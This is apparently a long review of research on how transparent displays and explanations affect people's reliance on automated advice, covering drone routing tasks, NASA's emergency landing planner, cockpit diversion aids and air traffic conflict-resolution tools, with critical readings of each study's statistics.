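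With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often but rejected wrong advice no more often than before. Transparency reduced underreliance and left overreliance unchanged. Students also made correct decisions faster, reported slightly lower workload and trusted the program more.

The paper describes this as more accurate use of automation, which is true but easy to misread. One of its measures of accuracy is *sensitivity*, a statistic that combines both kinds of decision:

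*sensitivity* = z(*share of correct advice accepted*) − z(*share of wrong advice accepted*)

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50 percent at zero. Suppose people accept 30 percent of wrong advice on either display, but accept 90 percent of correct advice with the fuller display, up from 80 percent. Their sensitivity rises from 1.37 to 1.81, although they catch no more of the wrong advice. They also become more inclined to agree overall, as the students in the experiment did.

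The decision times are consistent with students treating the bars as a finished calculation and seldom checking them. Reading a result is quicker than working it out, but finding an error means going back to the map. This is only an inference, because the researchers did not track where students looked. They also timed only correct decisions, so the times don't show how long students spent on the wrong advice they accepted.

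Other experiments with similar tasks suggest that the effect of a fuller display depends on how reliable people expect the program to be. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that a fuller display made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told participants how reliable the program was before each set of missions. The fuller display helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the program was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. People may examine the displayed reasons only when they already expect mistakes.

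### Adding a confidence label

A system could prompt people to look more closely by showing when it is unsure. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this by showing about half of their students a confidence label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the recommendation had a 90 percent chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60 percent.

The labels changed what students did but did not help overall. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. They took longer and reported higher workload. The fuller display did not reduce these problems, although it gave students the information they needed to tell correct advice from wrong advice.

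An earlier study, by McGuirl and Sarter in 2006, was more encouraging. Pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft relied less on wrong advice when they could see the system's current confidence. But low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it without examining anything would have been correct in 75 percent of those cases. Rejecting all low-confidence advice from the Western Australian program would have been correct only 40 percent of the time. A confidence label can therefore improve results without helping anyone understand a particular recommendation.

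Training people's trust directly has not worked better than a transparent display so far. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), a fuller display made participants' use of advice more accurate, but feedback meant to match their trust to the program's reliability did not.

### Letting operators choose how much they see

People who ask for more information might read it more carefully. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, with two experiments on 73 and 88 students. The vehicle task was nearly the same, but the advice was now right 80 percent of the time. Each student completed 50 missions with the sparse display, 50 with the fuller one and 50 with a choice between them.

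In the first experiment, students accepted 88 percent of correct advice with the sparse display, 92 percent with the fuller one and 91 percent when they could choose. Each set of 50 recommendations included 40 correct ones, so the fuller display led students to accept between one and two more correct recommendations per set. They rejected wrong advice most often with the sparse display and least often with the fuller one, although this difference was not statistically significant. Neither sensitivity nor decision time differed between the displays.

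The researchers suspected that the first experiment's design had hidden a benefit of the fuller display. Students saw each mission for six seconds before the advice appeared, and the sparse and fuller displays alternated unpredictably. The second experiment removed both features. The fuller display again increased acceptance of correct advice and this time also sped up decisions, but it still did not improve overall accuracy. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled these results with those of their earlier studies, the fuller display improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload.

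Letting students choose their display did not improve accuracy further, and in the first experiment it raised workload. Students chose the fuller display on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, although it did not slow them down. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they rated as difficult. They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

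The difficulty of a mission reasonably indicates whether a person needs help with the calculation, but it poorly predicts whether the advice is wrong. The program could fail to account for rain on a mission that looked easy, and an operator who opens the reasons only for hard cases would miss the error.

### Which benefits recur

Several reviews cover this literature, including those by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2020 and van de Merwe and colleagues in 2022. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft summarise the reviews as finding that transparency can help people use automation more accurately overall, usually without slowing them down or raising their workload.

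Other benefits are less consistent. Some of the vehicle experiments found higher trust, faster decisions or lower workload, while others found no change. Better rejection of wrong advice is the least dependable benefit. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft write that transparency affected every outcome in their experiment, but they overlook the rejection of wrong advice.

A broader review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, covers 20 papers on explanations from AI, with an average of 285 participants. Explanations increased trust and reliance in several of these studies. In others, they slowed people down or did not increase trust, and presenting several types of explanation at once raised mental effort. Higher trust would be an improvement only if people had been trusting the system too little.

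Most participants in the vehicle experiments were students, who may read a display differently from professionals. Transparency has generally helped performance in studies with experts in nuclear control rooms, ship navigation and other realistic settings, and in work with pilots on NASA's emergency landing planner. But experts in such studies are often supervising a system and deciding when to step in, so their results are hard to compare with those of students judging one recommendation at a time.

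### When the operator has other work

The Western Australian students had only one task, but Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, gave 24 US Army aviators four at once: responding to warning lights, retuning radios, keeping a drifting circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. Software estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate got too high, the software either suggested taking over a task or took it over without asking.

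In half of the ten-minute runs, an extra panel showed the workload estimate and the thresholds at which the automation would start or stop helping. In the other half, the aviators saw only the switches for each task. The panel gave mostly information of Lyons's second kind, about the system's assessment of the operator, so the study does not directly test the effect of giving reasons for a recommendation.

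Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel raised workload and reduced situation awareness, and they recommended hiding it by default, but most of their averages are in the opposite direction. The table below combines runs with suggested takeovers and runs with forced takeovers. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of their performance scores so that higher numbers mean more workload, but the table uses the original sign.

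| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating after the run (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | No |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Score on the warning lights (higher is better) | 65.2 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Anticipating what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | Yes |

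Misreading the reversed scores could explain the report's claim that the panel harmed multitasking and monitoring, but not its claim that hiding the panel improved anticipation, because the anticipation score was not reversed. Unless the published averages are wrong, the panel's one clear harm was poorer understanding, nearly all of it in the runs where the software took over tasks without asking.

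Asking first had a larger effect on understanding. The aviators scored an average of 0.84 when they made the decision and 0.64 when the software did. One question was which tasks had been automated, which is probably easier to remember after pressing the switch oneself.

The aviators also seemed to trust the automation more when it asked first, but the panel had no significant effect on trust. Vogl and colleagues inferred trust partly from how little time aviators spent looking at automated tasks. The automation had a target score of only 80 to 85 percent on those tasks, so looking away could equally indicate overreliance. The study did not measure whether aviators caught the automation's mistakes.

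### When seconds count

Even an operator with nothing else to do needs ten seconds to read a 40-word reason at 240 words per minute, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 150 metres in that time. The operator then has to check the reason against the map or a camera. More text and symbols can also clutter a display and make an urgent change harder to find. Tatasciore and colleagues left clutter and loading delays out of their experiments because students in a pilot study were already reluctant to choose the fuller display. Real systems may therefore have drawbacks that these results do not include.

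The reasons at level 2 are likely to take the most time. The current action and the expected arrival can each fit in a few words, while a reason may involve several factors that the operator has to compare with information elsewhere. If the drone will enter the smoke in ten seconds, the operator mainly needs to see the new heading and be able to override it, and the display can show the reason after the turn.

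This argument is plausible, but the vehicle experiments do not test it directly. The Western Australian displays added reasons and predictions together, so the results do not show which of them helped or whether either one hurt. The students' faster decisions show that a well-designed display of reasons can save time when it replaces a calculation. But in an earlier study by Tatasciore and Loft, a fuller display did not offset the accuracy people lost when they had to hurry.

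Detailed explanations may help more when the problem is unclear. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI system's help. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the most detailed explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) also compares types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator. It assesses performance separately from trust and preference, since the explanation people like best may not be the one that most improves their decisions.

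As a compromise, Vogl and colleagues suggest hiding the reasons until the operator asks for them. This keeps the screen clear, but it depends on people asking. Across the two Western Australian experiments on choice, 33 of 161 students never opened the fuller display. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, experts working with an automated agent rarely requested explanations, mainly because they were short of time. When they did ask, they usually did so because the agent had disagreed with their own first decision. An operator who has not yet formed a view of the situation would not have that reason to ask.

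## Explaining an emergency landing recommendation to pilots and dispatchers

A crew that has to divert usually has minutes to choose an airport, so it has time to read an explanation and check some of it. NASA researchers built a planner that recommends where to land, then spent several years testing ways to explain its advice to airline pilots.

### How the Emergency Landing Planner ranks airports

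In *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft* (2009), Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues presented NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, which looks for a route to each runway within range. Routes can never pass through terrain, but they can pass through bad weather, which adds risk. For each option, the planner estimates the chance of success in flight, on the approach and on the runway. Some of its rules are simple enough to work out by hand.

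| Factor | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weather on the way | An undamaged aircraft has a 90% chance of keeping control for each nautical mile of light weather, and 59% for each mile of extreme weather | Two miles of extreme weather: 35% |
| Cloud base | 0% at the height where pilots must see the runway or abandon the landing, rising to 100% at 1,000 feet above it | 500 feet above it: 50% |
| Visibility | 0% at half a mile, rising to 100% at 3 miles | 1 mile: 20% |
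| Runway length | The aircraft needs 40 feet for each knot of approach speed, after subtracting any headwind | 150 knots into a 25-knot headwind needs 5,000 feet, so a 4,500-foot runway gives 90% |

The planner multiplies the chances that apply to each stage, then multiplies the chance of failure by the number of people at risk, including people living under the approach path. With 100 people on board and a 2 percent chance of losing the aircraft on the way, the expected loss for that stage is two lives. Poor emergency services at the airport increase the estimate. The airport with the lowest expected loss of life ranks first.

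Some of these numbers are guesses. Meuleau and colleagues thought 59 percent might be too low, but kept it because it steered routes away from storms. They wanted only a rough ranking and did not intend to show the numbers to pilots.

### Crews who preferred the longer runway

*The Emergency Landing Planner Experiment*, by Meuleau, Neukom and colleagues, describes a 2010 test in which five airline crews used the planner in a full-motion simulator while flying aircraft with wing or tail damage. The cockpit display listed the airports in order, with each runway's length, distance and direction. Two-letter codes marked the main risks, such as "CE" for a low cloud ceiling.

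The planner made no measurable difference in good weather, because the best choice was usually a large airport nearby, which crews found easily. In bad weather, it generally sped up decisions. In a few of the hardest cases, crews took more than 20 minutes to decide with a simple list of nearby airports, but four to five minutes with the planner.

Several crews rejected good advice. In one scenario, the top-ranked airport had a 7,000-foot runway, good visibility and a strong headwind. Colorado Springs had a 13,000-foot runway but ranked low because it had blowing snow, one mile of visibility and a strong crosswind. Almost every crew that chose Colorado Springs crashed, while those that took the top option generally landed safely. A fuller explanation might have reduced this underreliance, since a two-letter code identifies a risk without showing how serious it is. The numbers are small, though,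 and crews became familiar with the scenarios as the test went on.

Pilots who used the planner on the ground to help an airliner with a single pilot also had trouble understanding its recommendations. *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015) collected responses from 35 airline pilots. In 27 percent of trials, the pilots did not report understanding why the top airport was ranked first. "No clue why the recommendations were picked," one wrote. The script required them to accept the top choice in the end, so the study does not show when they would have refused it.

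### Adding a probability, then reasons

NASA later used the planner's algorithm in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a successor for ground staff. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (2016), Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested three ways of presenting its advice. Twelve airline pilots each acted as a dispatcher six times, and each time had to find airports for six aircraft quickly.

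The simplest display showed the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance. The second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55 percent. The third also gave reasons for that figure, covering the flight to the airport, the approach and the landing. With all three, pilots could open the weather reports and airport charts behind the advice, or ask about other airports. The best option had an 80 to 100 percent chance of success for half of the aircraft and a 40 to 65 percent chance for the other half.

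Trust was lowest with the recommendation alone and highest with reasons, a statistically significant difference. Checking mostly went the other way.

| What pilots did | Recommendation alone | With the probability, or the probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the weather or charts, low-risk aircraft | 62% | 28–34% |
| Opened the weather or charts, high-risk aircraft | 65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 37–38% |
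| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76–78% |

The paper's abstract reports that agreement with the planner also rose with explanation, but the results section reports no significant effect. Pilots followed the recommendation 73 to 95 percent of the time across all conditions. The results section also reports that agreement increased with risk, but the discussion gives lower agreement for high-risk aircraft (73 to 86 percent) than for low-risk ones (79 to 95 percent). The discussion's version makes more sense because pilots also searched harder for alternatives when the risk was high.

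Once pilots had the percentage, the written reasons made almost no difference to their checking. Pilots seem to have used the number to decide where to focus. That is sensible if the number is right, but it came from a planner whose designers had thought its figures too rough to display.

Pilots lost nothing by checking less in this experiment, because the recommended airport was always the best one the planner could find. The study therefore can't show whether they would have caught bad advice. Pilots checked recommendations least when the success probability was high, so a wrong recommendation with a high probability would be the most dangerous case.

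### When the planner lacked a key fact

An earlier experiment did include bad advice. In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014), 12 commercial pilots worked through six diversions on slides. In three of them, the planner lacked information the pilots had been given, such as a passenger's medical emergency, so its ranking did not suit the situation. Pilots saw the options in random order and ranked them from first to fifth choice.

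The table gives the correlation between the pilots' rankings and the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| | Basic information | With probability | With probability and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Planner lacked a key fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

In the second row, pilots should have departed from the planner's ranking, but they stayed closest to it when they saw its reasons. Ho and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too convincing. The change was not statistically significant, and differences between the scenarios could also have caused it. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons, and their trust was significantly higher with it than with the basic information. A designer who looked only at preference and trust would have missed the possible problem in the second row.

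### Letting the operator change the weights

A dispatcher who has information the planner lacks needs some way to use it. A later version of the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner scored airports on fuel, distance, weather, terrain and facilities as well as risk, and let the operator change how much each factor counted. The basic calculation is a weighted sum:

*airport's score* = sum of (*weight of each factor* × *airport's rating on that factor*)

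Suppose a passenger is seriously ill and two airports are within reach. Airport A is closer, but airport B has a hospital next to it.

| Factor | Weight | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| Medical care nearby | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Weather and runway | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| **Total score** | | **46** | **53** |

Airport B ranks first when nearby medical care has a weight of 3. If the dispatcher learns that an ambulance crew with the right equipment can meet the aircraft at either airport, nearby medical care matters less. Lowering its weight to 1 gives A 38 points and B 35, which puts A first. The two airports tie at a weight of 1.6.

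The original planner multiplied its ratings, so a zero for a disqualifying problem, such as a cloud base too low for a landing, ruled the airport out. With a weighted sum, that airport can still score well if its other ratings are good, unless the software removes it first.

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a planner with visible, adjustable weights on four dispatchers and two pilots. Each participant monitored up to 30 aircraft for 50 minutes with the new features and 50 minutes without, and made about six diversions each time. Choosing a type of emergency set the weights in advance. In one medical emergency, the planner ranked Cheyenne above Denver, which was closer, because Cheyenne had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. A table showed these distances and travel times instead of abstract scores.

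All six participants preferred the new version. Their confidence in the airports they had chosen averaged 7.8 out of 9 with it and 6.3 without it, a significant difference. They also rated the planner's own recommendations as more acceptable, but with so few people that difference could easily be due to chance.

The new version combined the weights with the table and an electronic checklist, so the study cannot separate their effects. These results are all ratings, so it is also unclear whether the participants' extra confidence was justified. Shively (2017) writes in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* that the project's ratings and behavioural data suggest both advantages and disadvantages.

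Adjusting the weights also cannot make up for a factor the planner leaves out. If airport A in the example has just run out of parking space, no setting of the three weights will account for that.

### The Hanover experiment

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) built a missing factor of this kind into a test with 32 professional pilots. Each pilot flew three simulated emergencies alone with one of four versions of a diversion aid, with eight pilots per version.

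All four versions had a map and a table of nearby airports with their runways, weather, flight times and remaining fuel. The version without AI showed only the map and table, and only after the emergency had started. The recommendation version ranked the airports by a weighted score and marked up to three as recommended. The continuous version ran throughout the flight and highlighted possible problems in yellow or red, but made no recommendations. The fourth version gave continuous hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

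In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which had good ground connections to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would divert there too, and the aid did not account for traffic. Hanover had filled up in the real closure behind this scenario. If a pilot asked about traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of room.

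| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided Hanover because of traffic | Risk of choosing Hanover relative to no AI (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 (0.92 to 39.18) | 0.02 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 (0.56 to 28.40) | 0.14 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 (0.39 to 23.07) | 0.28 |

The p-values come from one-sided Fisher's exact tests, which calculate how often chance alone would produce an increase at least this large over the version without AI. Only the result for recommendations is significant at the usual 5 percent level. That result is fragile because its interval runs from slightly less risk than without AI to 39 times as much, and it would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for three comparisons.

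Zhang and colleagues conclude that continuous support reduces overreliance on recommendations. The counts are consistent with that conclusion, but the same test comparing six of eight with three of eight gives a p-value of about 0.16. The experiment provides stronger evidence that recommendations can mislead professionals than that continuous hints solve the problem.

The researchers had told every pilot that the AI considered only what was in the table, so a general statement of a system's limits may not be enough. A note beside the recommendation saying that traffic at Hanover was unknown might work better, because it would remind pilots to ask about traffic while they were deciding, but the experiment did not test this.

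Hints on a display can also cause trouble by steering people towards a particular airport without recommending it. Berlin, a good alternative, had slightly wet runways, which the three AI versions highlighted in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those who saw the red highlighting found it hard to ignore, even though they judged the runway safe. One said the highlighting was why they had looked at Hanover.

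### Reasoning backward and forward

Zhang and colleagues attribute the results to the direction of the pilots' reasoning. A pilot who reasons *backward* starts with the recommendation and looks for something wrong with it. Hanover has a suitable runway, acceptable weather and enough fuel on arrival, so the pilot finds no fault with it. The table doesn't include traffic, and nothing else prompts the pilot to consider it.

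A pilot who reasons *forward* starts with the situation. Hamburg has closed, so every aircraft heading there needs another airport, and most crews will think of Hanover first. Hanover may therefore be busy, so the pilot asks air traffic control about it and goes to Berlin. Of the eight pilots who were given only recommendations, three set them aside and thought through the situation themselves first. Two of those three were the only pilots in the group who considered traffic.

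Continuous hints are meant to encourage forward reasoning by helping pilots form a plan before anything goes wrong. The hints worked best when a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Several pilots with hints had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, and a recommendation then confirmed their plan. Pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). In the Hamburg scenario, pilots had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, so their plans were of little use when the destination closed and they had plenty of time.

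Pilots were no faster with recommendations alone than with hints alone in any of the three emergencies, probably because they spent the time they had saved checking the recommendation.

This aid also let pilots edit the criteria behind its recommendations. Some relaxed them until the aid recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the result as confirmation. That result is weak support for their choice, because they had adjusted the criteria to produce it. One pilot tried this but couldn't get the aid to recommend his preferred airport, which prompted him to reconsider. That was probably more useful than getting the recommendation he wanted.

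In the interviews, 17 of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the system took into account, such as whether the flight time included the approach. Only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. Thirty said its greatest benefit was bringing the information together in one place, which the version without AI also did.

### Cockpit assistants in 2025 and 2026

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has tested several diversion aids with airline pilots. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed 14 pilots one of these aids over video calls. The aid weights five factors equally, including crosswind and spare runway length. Pilots rated most features as helpful, but 13 of the 14 said its filter for airports their airline uses did not cover the airline's needs. They suggested adding maintenance and medical care, which a pilot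 would otherwise have to remember. The study used two malfunctions, neither of them urgent, and did not test wrong advice.

In a follow-up study, seven crews of two used the app in a full-motion A320 simulator (Gonzalez Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *DLR Project NICo*). The crews rated it favourably and reported low workload. Working in pairs is more realistic than flying solo, as pilots did in the Hanover experiment, and a second pilot might notice what the first has missed. But the emergency was again not urgent. *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit* (Djartov and Würfel, 2025) also reports that pilots found an airport-selection assistant helpful.

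According to DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted*, four test pilots used another AI assistant during simulated in-flight emergencies in a four-seat aircraft in May 2025. DLR and its partners designed the assistant to reduce workload. A lower workload could give pilots more time to check its advice, or it could make checking seem less necessary.

Some researchers want software to learn from pilots how to choose an airport. *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* uses 7,140 emergency scenarios derived from a survey of professional pilots to compare neural networks with rule-based models that people can read. A model trained this way may give reasons that pilots find familiar, but it could also learn mistakes like those of the professional crews who chose the long runway at Colorado Springs.

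There is still little evidence from pilots on assistants that use language models. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant that changes its visual, spoken and written prompts according to the pilot's mental workload. In a virtual-reality cockpit, pilots completed preflight tasks faster with it than with a paper checklist, but the researchers call the figures only indicative because the group was small. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes an adviser that combines live flight-simulator data with aircraft manuals, and reports an initial evaluation with professional pilots. Neither evaluation shows whether a pilot would notice a wrong instruction.

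*AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models, without pilots, on emergency procedures from the handbooks of particular aircraft. The models sometimes skipped steps when they repeated a task, and sometimes followed general flying knowledge where the aircraft required something different. An explanation could make the second kind of error more convincing, because the reasoning would be correct for many other aircraft. A skipped step, like the traffic at Hanover, is hard to spot because a pilot who checks only what is on the screen will not see what is missing. The pilot would have to compare the advice with the aircraft's own checklist to catch either error.

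## Explaining conflict-resolution advice to air traffic controllers

An air traffic controller may be watching 20 aircraft when two of them are on course to pass too close together. At cruising altitude, aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Researchers are developing planning tools that spot such a conflict several minutes ahead and propose a solution, such as turning one aircraft 15 degrees right. They also call this proposal a resolution advisory, but unlike a TCAS advisory, it goes to the controller.

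Most conflicts have several safe solutions, so a controller can disagree with a tool that has made no mistake. *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis (Westin, 2017), suggests that this partly explains why controllers rejected earlier tools. One of them, EUROCONTROL's Conflict Resolution Assistant, listed solutions based on controllers' rules of thumb. Controllers in small trials liked it overall, but they spent a lot of time searching the list for the solution they preferred. Controllers at the Lisbon centre favoured turns, while those at Malmö favoured altitude changes.

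Westin's remedy is to increase *strategic conformance*, the degree to which a system's solution matches how the individual operator would have solved the problem. The alternative is to show controllers enough about the conflict to judge an unfamiliar solution. Researchers have tested both, often with the same display.

### The solution-space diagram

When a controller selects an aircraft, the solution-space diagram appears around it and shows every combination of speed and heading it could fly, and which of them would bring it too close to another aircraft. Direction from the centre represents heading and distance represents speed, so an arrow shows the aircraft's current motion. Two circles mark its lowest and highest speeds. Each nearby aircraft adds a wedge-shaped no-go area, and if the tip of the arrow lies inside one, the two aircraft are in conflict.

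Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 480 knots. Aircraft B is 40 nautical miles farther north and 40 miles to the east, flying west at the same speed and altitude. They will collide in five minutes. The software works out A's no-go area in three steps:

1. It subtracts B's velocity from A's, which gives A's motion relative to B. Here A is moving northeast, straight at B, which is 56.6 miles away.
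2. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B. Seen from A, the circle extends 5.1 degrees to either side of B, because 5 / 56.6 is the sine of 5.1 degrees. Any relative motion within that range leads to a loss of separation.
3. It adds B's velocity back, which turns this range of directions into a wedge of speeds and headings for A.

Because the two speeds are equal in this example, turning A changes the direction of its relative motion by half the angle of the turn. If A turns at once and both aircraft then fly straight:

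*closest distance* = 56.6 × sin(*turn* / 2)

| Instruction to A | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Position on the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | No-go area |
| Turn 10 degrees right | 4.9 | Just inside the no-go area |
| Turn 15 degrees right | 7.4 | Clear |
| Turn 20 degrees right | 9.8 | Clear |
| Slow to 400 knots | 5.1 | Just clear |

A right turn takes aircraft A behind B, and a left turn of the same size takes it in front of B at the same distance. Slowing down would also work in theory, but airliners at cruising altitude fly close to their performance limits and have little room to change speed.

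If a tool proposed the 10-degree turn, the controller could see that the new arrow still ended in the no-go area. The diagram comes from the geometry of the traffic and not from the tool's reasoning, so it can expose a mistake in that reasoning. But it assumes B will keep flying straight, so it would miss a conflict caused by B's next planned turn. It also doesn't show whether 15 degrees is better than 20.

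### Advice copied from the controller

The MUFASA project tested strategic conformance with 16 controllers at Shannon in Ireland, a few of them still in training. They first solved conflicts in short traffic scenarios without advice, using a simplified diagram that showed only the headings available at the aircraft's current speed. The researchers then spent two weeks turning these solutions into advice. When the controllers returned, a supposedly automated tool proposed solutions to the same conflicts, half of them the controller's own and half a colleague's different but workable ones. The researchers had rotated the scenarios and renamed the entry and exit points, and the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

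Controllers accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9. Both differences were statistically significant. Westin counts 256 pieces of advice of each kind, but the thesis describes 16 aided runs per controller, which would produce only half as many.

Even so, the controllers rejected their own solutions 64 times (25 percent of cases). TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* reports 61 rejections.

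Traffic load affected acceptance about as much as the source of the solution did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of advice in busy scenarios and 57.0 percent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. That would be a problem in real operations, because controllers are most likely to want help when traffic is heavy.

MUFASA could not measure overreliance because all the advice was safe and the researchers had told the controllers so. Westin also warns that controllers can come to trust a personalised system regardless of how well it performs. If a controller habitually left too little room between aircraft, a tool that copied that controller would do the same, and the controller would have little reason to object.

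### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In a 2015 follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested three possible explanations on 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. Controllers might be inconsistent, be biased against automation, or not have understood the advice from the display.

To test consistency, the researchers gave all 14 controllers the same right-angle conflict four times, mixed in with other scenarios. Seven always sent the aircraft they were controlling behind the other one, four always sent it in front, and three did each twice. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Most controllers therefore had a general rule and varied the details, so an exact copy of a controller's earlier solution could differ from what that controller wanted the next time.

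To test for bias, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some advice came from another controller and some from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, so acceptance rates could hardly differ between the two sources. They rated the supposedly human advice as slightly safer and closer to their own approach, but because of technical problems, most of the data covered only four people. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One had followed every suggestion and "had no reason to distrust them".

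The nine trainees found the reason for a solution much easier to understand with the full diagram than with the simplified one, though they also found the full diagram more cluttered. They accepted 72 percent of proposals with each diagram. They accepted 14 of 18 proposals based on their own approach and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Westin and colleagues concluded that inconsistency could have caused the rejections in MUFASA, but that neither the source of the advice nor the display had been shown to cause them. Inconsistency is the most convincing of the three explanations, although a study of one conflict cannot show how much of the 25 percent inconsistency accounts for.

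### Personal, group and optimised advice

MUFASA had only imitated an automated adviser. The later MAHALO project used machine learning to generate the advice and varied how much explanation the display gave. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues describe simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. Two controllers' data were faulty, which left 18 Italians and 14 Swedes in the analysis.

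Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised an agent that handled routine tasks and proposed a heading for each conflict. The advice followed the controller's own preferences, those of the group, or an algorithm that minimised detours while keeping aircraft apart. The simplest display showed only a line for the proposed heading. The second added the solution-space diagram, and the third also included text stating how far apart the aircraft would pass. Controllers saw all nine combinations of advice and display in each of two scenarios, and they could adjust the advice before using it.

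The personal advice was the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers had planned to train a neural network for each controller on images of the diagram, but they had only six solutions per conflict from each person, and most people's solutions varied. So they built the personal advice from whatever patterns they could find. The network for the group had enough data to work adequately.

No type of advice came out best throughout.

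| Simulation | Distance the optimised advice aimed for (nautical miles) | Advice with the highest agreement ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, scenario A | 6.6 | Optimised |
| Italy, scenario B | 7.7 | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, scenario A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, scenario B | 10.5 | Personal and group |

Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes an advisory system more acceptable. The Swedish results fit that conclusion, but in scenario A the Italians agreed significantly more with the optimised advice than with their own supposed preferences. The optimised advice also differed between the countries. In Italy it arrived about 20 seconds into the scenario with a tight target margin, while in Sweden it arrived after more than a minute and a half with a wide one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of matching a controller's preferences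 from the effect of good timing or a sensible margin.

### When a better explanation lowers acceptance

The researchers had expected fuller displays to make controllers view the advice more favourably. Transparency had no significant main effect on any of the controllers' responses, and the trend was towards less favourable ones.

Westin and colleagues argue that this may mean the explanations worked. Suppose a tool proposes the 15-degree turn from the earlier example, and the controller likes to keep aircraft about 10 miles apart. The turn looks reasonable when it is drawn as a line on the screen. When text states that the aircraft will pass 7.4 miles apart, the controller sees that this is closer than they like and adds five degrees. The controller accepts the advice less readily because they understand it better. On this view, an explanation should help the controller make an informed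 decision about whether to accept the advice.

The researchers split each country's controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation was to the distance the optimised advice aimed for. In Italy's scenario B with the fullest display, the half with similar preferences changed the planned separation by a median of 0 miles, compared with 2.57 miles for the other half. In Italy's scenario A, when controllers saw only the line, the half with different preferences agreed with the advice more than the half with similar preferences. With the full explanation, the half with similar preferences agreed more, but that difference was not significant.

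This reasonably supports the argument, but the analysis has limits. Seven measures, three displays and four simulations allow 84 comparisons, of which 11 were significant. Chance alone would produce about four. The researchers also chose the split after noticing that controllers' preferences tended to fall into two groups.

The disagreements were also about preference. A controller who widens a safe 7-mile gap to 10 miles has noticed how the advice differs from their habits, which is easier than noticing that advice is unsafe. MAHALO shows why a rise or fall in the acceptance rate can't tell us whether an explanation worked.

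### Showing which aircraft matter

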